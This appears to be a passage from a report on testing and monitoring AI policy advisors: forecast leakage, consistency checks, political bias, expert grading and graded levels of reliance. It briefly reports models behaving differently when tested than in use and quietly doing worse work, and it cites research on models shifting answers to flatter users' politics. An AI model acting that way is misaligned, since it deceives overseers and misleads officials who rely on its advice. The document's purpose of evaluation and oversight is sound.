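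Even a perfect replay of a past decision can score an AI advisor's forecasts only for the policy the government chose, not for those it rejected. Most replays are also far from perfect, because information about the outcome leaks to the advisor.

One source of leaks is the model's training text. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that even a partial memory can distort the score. Suppose an advisor without any leaked information would have given a 40% chance to a fall in supply that did happen. Its Brier score would be (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If traces of later news reports move the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score improves to 0.09. Half of the possible leak has removed three-quarters of the error. More generally, moving a share *w* of the way to the truth removes this share of the error:

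1 − (1 − w)²

The distortion is greatest when an outcome surprised people and then received a lot of coverage. Many of the decisions a department would most like to replay had outcomes like this.

Testers usually look for leaks by checking whether a model does better on events from before its training ended than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie applied a similar check to five leading models, using only events from after their training, so the models could not have memorised any outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on questions about the earlier events. Models have more information about the period just before their training ended, which helps them with events soon afterwards.

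Zhang and Stadie suggest two better methods. Testers can look for a sudden jump in errors exactly at the training cutoff, or compare the model with a similar one that could not have seen the outcomes. These methods showed no significant leak at the tested cutoffs in five models that had done better on older questions. A department can therefore sometimes still use the results of a replay, but only if it has a suitable reference point.

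Search tools also leak answers. Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after the outcomes were known and told the services to return only earlier pages. For up to 92% of the questions, the results practically stated the answer. For example, a website might replace a preview of a football match with the final score but leave the original date on the page.

Careful filtering helps but does not remove every leak. In an audit reported in *OracleProto* (2026), 1.37% of 10,000 search results that had passed a filter still contained a fact from after the cutoff. If these leaks were spread evenly, an advisor that read 50 filtered results would have about an even chance of seeing at least one later fact, though not necessarily the answer. Using the known answer to filter creates another problem, because what the filter removes can depend on the outcome (*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's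 Tomorrows*, 2026).

The choice of cases can also give the answer away. Paleka and colleagues compare a replay to a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because no one could confirm a no until 2040. Similarly, if a department replayed only rent caps known for failing, an advisor could score well by always predicting failure.

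The best protection is to save the evidence before anyone knows the outcome. Tao and colleagues recorded search results every two days while their questions were open. A department could likewise save every paper and search result available on the day of a major decision. But a model trained after the outcome may still know it, so Tao and colleagues test a model only on questions that opened after its release.

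Another solution is to train models only on text from before a chosen date, as *DatedGPT* (2026) describes. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) suggests that policymakers could use such models to explore how people might respond to a reform. These models avoid the leak, but one can learn little from their results about the different model that the minister would consult.

An advisor that does well in a replay should therefore be tested live before it is trusted. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers still need to check directly how well replay results match live performance.

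### Contradictions and changes of answer

Some errors can be found before the outcome is known. If an advisor gives two incompatible answers, at least one is wrong, so a department can check a three-year forecast for contradictions on the day it arrives. But consistent answers are not enough to justify trust, because an advisor can repeat the same mistake every time.

The simplest check is to ask the same question several times in the same words, then in different words. Repeating the exact wording first shows how much the answer varies by chance. If ten identical requests give forecasts between 66% and 74%, the forecast from a reworded request is concerning if it is 50%, but not if it is 72%.

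Testing a model only once on each question can overstate its reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and close variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. For the other models, the gap between what they could do and what they did reliably was sometimes much larger.

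Because the researchers selected questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, the results can't be used as an error rate for policy briefs. They are still a good reason to count a test question as passed only if the advisor gets every repeat and variant right, and to be especially careful with charts and maps.

**The asker's politics.** The department should next change who appears to be asking. Officials could request the same supply forecast on behalf of the minister's party, on behalf of the opposition and without naming a party, keeping the facts fixed as Fu and colleagues did. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also vary the political assumptions built into a question, such as the assumption that landlords are to blame for high rents.

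Instructions to the model may not solve the problem. Fu and colleagues gave five models political personas. This changed the models' starting positions but had little effect on how far users' politics moved them. None of the personas was a neutral civil servant, so a department would have to test that persona itself. It should also test long conversations. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites research in which sustained argument produced two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question.

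**Probabilities that must fit together.** Suppose the advisor gives a 40% chance that interest rates will rise. It forecasts a 90% chance that supply will fall if they do and a 40% chance if they don't. Together these imply:

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60

If the advisor also gives a 70% chance that supply will fall, at least one of its four figures is wrong. The minister can't tell from the arithmetic which are wrong, but she can ask for the reasoning behind each figure.

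*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) develops ten checks of this kind. Models that passed more of them generally had better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks but weak for others. Making one forecaster's answers consistent with each other did not make them more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports more success with a method that examines the reasoning behind conflicting forecasts before reconciling them.

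Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how badly a model's probabilities contradict each other by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against them. They asked 15 models about future share returns. One set of answers gave 40% and 38% to two separate ranges but 82% to the two combined, which should have been 78%. The guaranteed profit was about 100 times larger for the worst model than for the best, although their Brier scores, which measure forecast accuracy, were fairly close. Adding irrelevant details to the request could make contradictions ten times worse, so a department should test an advisor with the long, messy prompts its officials actually write.

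Andrews and Sarkar also stress that a coherent advisor can be inaccurate. An advisor that assigned 100% probability to supply falling by exactly 12% could answer every related question consistently and still be wrong.

Simple checks are becoming less useful because newer models mostly pass them. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models on harder problems that required inferring a hidden cause from records. On average, the two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, contradicted themselves by the equivalent of giving the same probability as 70% in one place and about 72% in another. Contradictions this small would rarely affect a decision, but other models did worse, and longer reasoning did not predict better results.

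### Substitutes for a right answer on contested policy

Once the minister has chosen her values, the department can test whether the advisor follows them, even on questions that no outcome can settle. In the speed-limit example, if she values preventing a death at €3 million, the advisor should recommend the lower limit when she values an hour of travel time at €10 and the existing limit when she values it at €20. Its estimates of two deaths and 400,000 hours should be the same in both answers.

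In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) used a computer search to select measures against harms from AI in the media, varying the weights given to harm reduction, cost and public support. The search selected only a few cheap, popular measures when the weights were equal, but many when harm reduction was weighted heavily. The method relies on a language model's estimates of perceived harm, so it can't show which measures would work. But testers can use it to check whether a recommendation depends on one particular set of weights.

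The department can also score the factual predictions in a recommendation. Advice to drop the cap might depend on forecasts of supply, average rents and evictions. Officials should choose these outcomes, so the advisor can't omit the ones it is likely to get wrong. This test is a proposal, and good scores would support only the factual part of the advice.

Another test is whether the advisor can argue each side's case as its supporters would. The economist Bryan Caplan has proposed an "ideological Turing test", in which someone tries to state an opponent's view so well that readers can't tell them from a real supporter. The department could mix the advisor's case for tenants with statements by tenants' groups and ask tenants to pick out the machine's. It could then repeat the test with landlords. If neither group does better than chance, the advisor can at least imitate how both sides argue,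 and may understand it. Both cases could still leave out people with no organised group, such as subtenants.

Debate between advisors might expose such omissions. One advisor argues for the rent cap, another argues against it, and an official judges. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate between language models in 2024, using questions about stories that the judges could not read in full. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with a debate, compared with 60% without help. Those questions had right answers, whereas a debate about rent caps could reward the more persuasive side.

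*Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025) describes AI agents that debate whether interest rates should be higher or lower, to predict the Federal Reserve's decisions rather than improve them. A department that wanted to use debate for advice could first deliberately leave something out of one side's case and check whether the other side found the omission.

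Expert grading is the most direct substitute. Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026) used it in *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*. They collected 493 recommendations from 110 British and American reports on care homes, foster care and child protection, then gave language models the evidence from each report and asked for a recommendation. Experts with experience in government policymaking graded a sample written by GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

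On a scale from 1 to 3, the experts gave the recommendations average scores of about 2.8 for fluency and 2.9 for coherence, but they considered only about 60% of them actionable. A department that judged the recommendations by how well they read would therefore have overrated many of them. The experts did not grade the original human recommendations in the same way, so it is unclear whether people would do better or worse.

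The study also shows why a department shouldn't leave the grading to software. Edwards and colleagues compared the experts' ratings with six automatic measures, including ratings by three language models. None of the six had a correlation above 0.5 with the experts' ratings. Two of the three models also gave higher scores to their own recommendations. The experts often disagreed with each other, so some of the mismatch reflects how hard the task is.

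A fairer test would compare the AI's briefs with officials' briefs, without telling graders who wrote which. Each brief would need several graders, including people who disagree with each other about rent control. They should grade factual accuracy, missing options and unstated value judgments separately, because a single mark could mostly reflect whether they liked the conclusion.

### Testing officials and the advisor together

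The department should also run exercises in which officials receive advice with planted errors. Researchers have done this with doctors and radiologists, but doing it with ministers and their staff would be new. Green wants evidence that oversight works before an agency adopts an algorithm, and these exercises would provide it.

The exercise needs one group of officials without AI, one with accurate AI advice and one with some faulty AI advice. The group without AI, which the trial with doctors in Pakistan lacked, would show whether faulty advice is worse than none. The errors should include invented sources, misread studies and altered forecasts. Some briefs should also omit a good option, such as a housing allowance, because officials can't catch an omission by checking the text line by line.

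Suppose one official reviews 200 pieces of advice, 40 of them faulty. She overrides 16 of the faulty ones and 16 of the 160 good ones. She is therefore four times as likely to override faulty advice as good advice (*h*/*f* = 4), and her overrides help only if the advisor is right less than 80% of the time. But with a sample this small, the true ratio could plausibly be between 2.2 and 7.3, so the 80% limit could be anywhere from about 69% to 88%. The department would learn more by combining several officials' results.

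Even then, the exercise may overstate how well officials catch errors, because people who know that one brief in five contains an error will probably read more carefully than usual. The department could make the test more realistic by planting fewer errors over a longer period, using past or invented cases so that the errors don't affect real decisions.

### After approval

A model may perform differently in tests than in use, or do worse work without saying so, as OpenAI reported of one of its own models in November 2026. The department should therefore monitor the advisor after approving it by continuing to score its real forecasts, mixing in test questions that look like ordinary requests, and having officials redo a random sample of its work without seeing its answers.

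The department should also decide in advance what result would count as a warning. If the advisor was right 80% of the time when it was approved, the department could suspend it whenever it gets 72 or fewer right on 100 new questions. This rule would suspend the advisor about 3% of the time if its accuracy were still 80%, and about 70% of the time if its accuracy had fallen to 70%. A higher cutoff would catch more declines but cause more false alarms.

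### A ladder of permitted reliance

A department can approve an AI advisor in steps, as the table proposes. Each step requires its own evidence and the evidence for all the steps above it. The numbers are starting points for a department to adjust, not established standards.

| What officials may use | Evidence for allowing it | Reasons to step down |
|---|---|---|
| Background reading | A sample of facts and citations matches the original sources | Invented sources or repeated factual errors |
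| Lists of options and first drafts | Experts rate its briefs as highly as officials' without knowing who wrote them, and its facts don't change with the asker's politics | Reviewers find important omissions or one-sided evidence |
| A forecast to weigh with other evidence | It beats a base rate on at least 100 live questions of the same kind and passes the consistency checks | Its advantage over the base rate disappears |
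| A default forecast, which officials adopt unless they record a reason not to | It clearly beats the department on several hundred shared questions, and exercises show that officials' overrides usually do harm | More than half of the recorded overrides turn out to be right |
| A default recommendation | The minister has published the values it must apply, and the decision recurs often enough to check the results | The law, the minister's priorities or the type of case changes |

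An AI advisor needs testing even if officials use it only for background reading. In *PolicyLLM*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 older models about 21,000 questions on Chinese and American policy. The models did worse at recalling dates, terms and provisions than at applying policies to practical problems. Exams like this can rule out a weak model with little effort, but a high score shows knowledge of policy rather than skill at advising on it.

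An advisor may deserve more trust on some tasks than on others. In *Policy-as-Skill*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) tested a language model on 600 tasks, such as checking compliance and classifying risks. Adding fixed rules that could change the model's decisions raised overall accuracy from 54% to 61%, but lowered accuracy on risk classification by 23 percentage points. The overall gain came mostly from tasks about conflicting policies, where the right answer was always to ask for human review. The researchers had used these tasks while developing the system, so a department should keep some test questions that its supplier never sees.

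A new model version, search tool or set of standing instructions should always trigger a step down, even if the supplier calls the new version an improvement. The department can repeat the consistency checks and the exercises with officials within weeks, but a new model may have learned the answers to old forecasting questions in training. The department therefore needs to test it on new live questions before officials treat its forecasts as the default again.

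Mohsenzadegan and colleagues propose recording the version, evidence and review rules behind every answer, so that an organisation can rerun old cases and see what changed. If the supplier allows it, the department could also keep using the old version while both it and the new one answer the same new questions. Otherwise, if the supplier updates its model every few months, the advisor might never complete the longer tests, and officials would have to leave it on a lower step.
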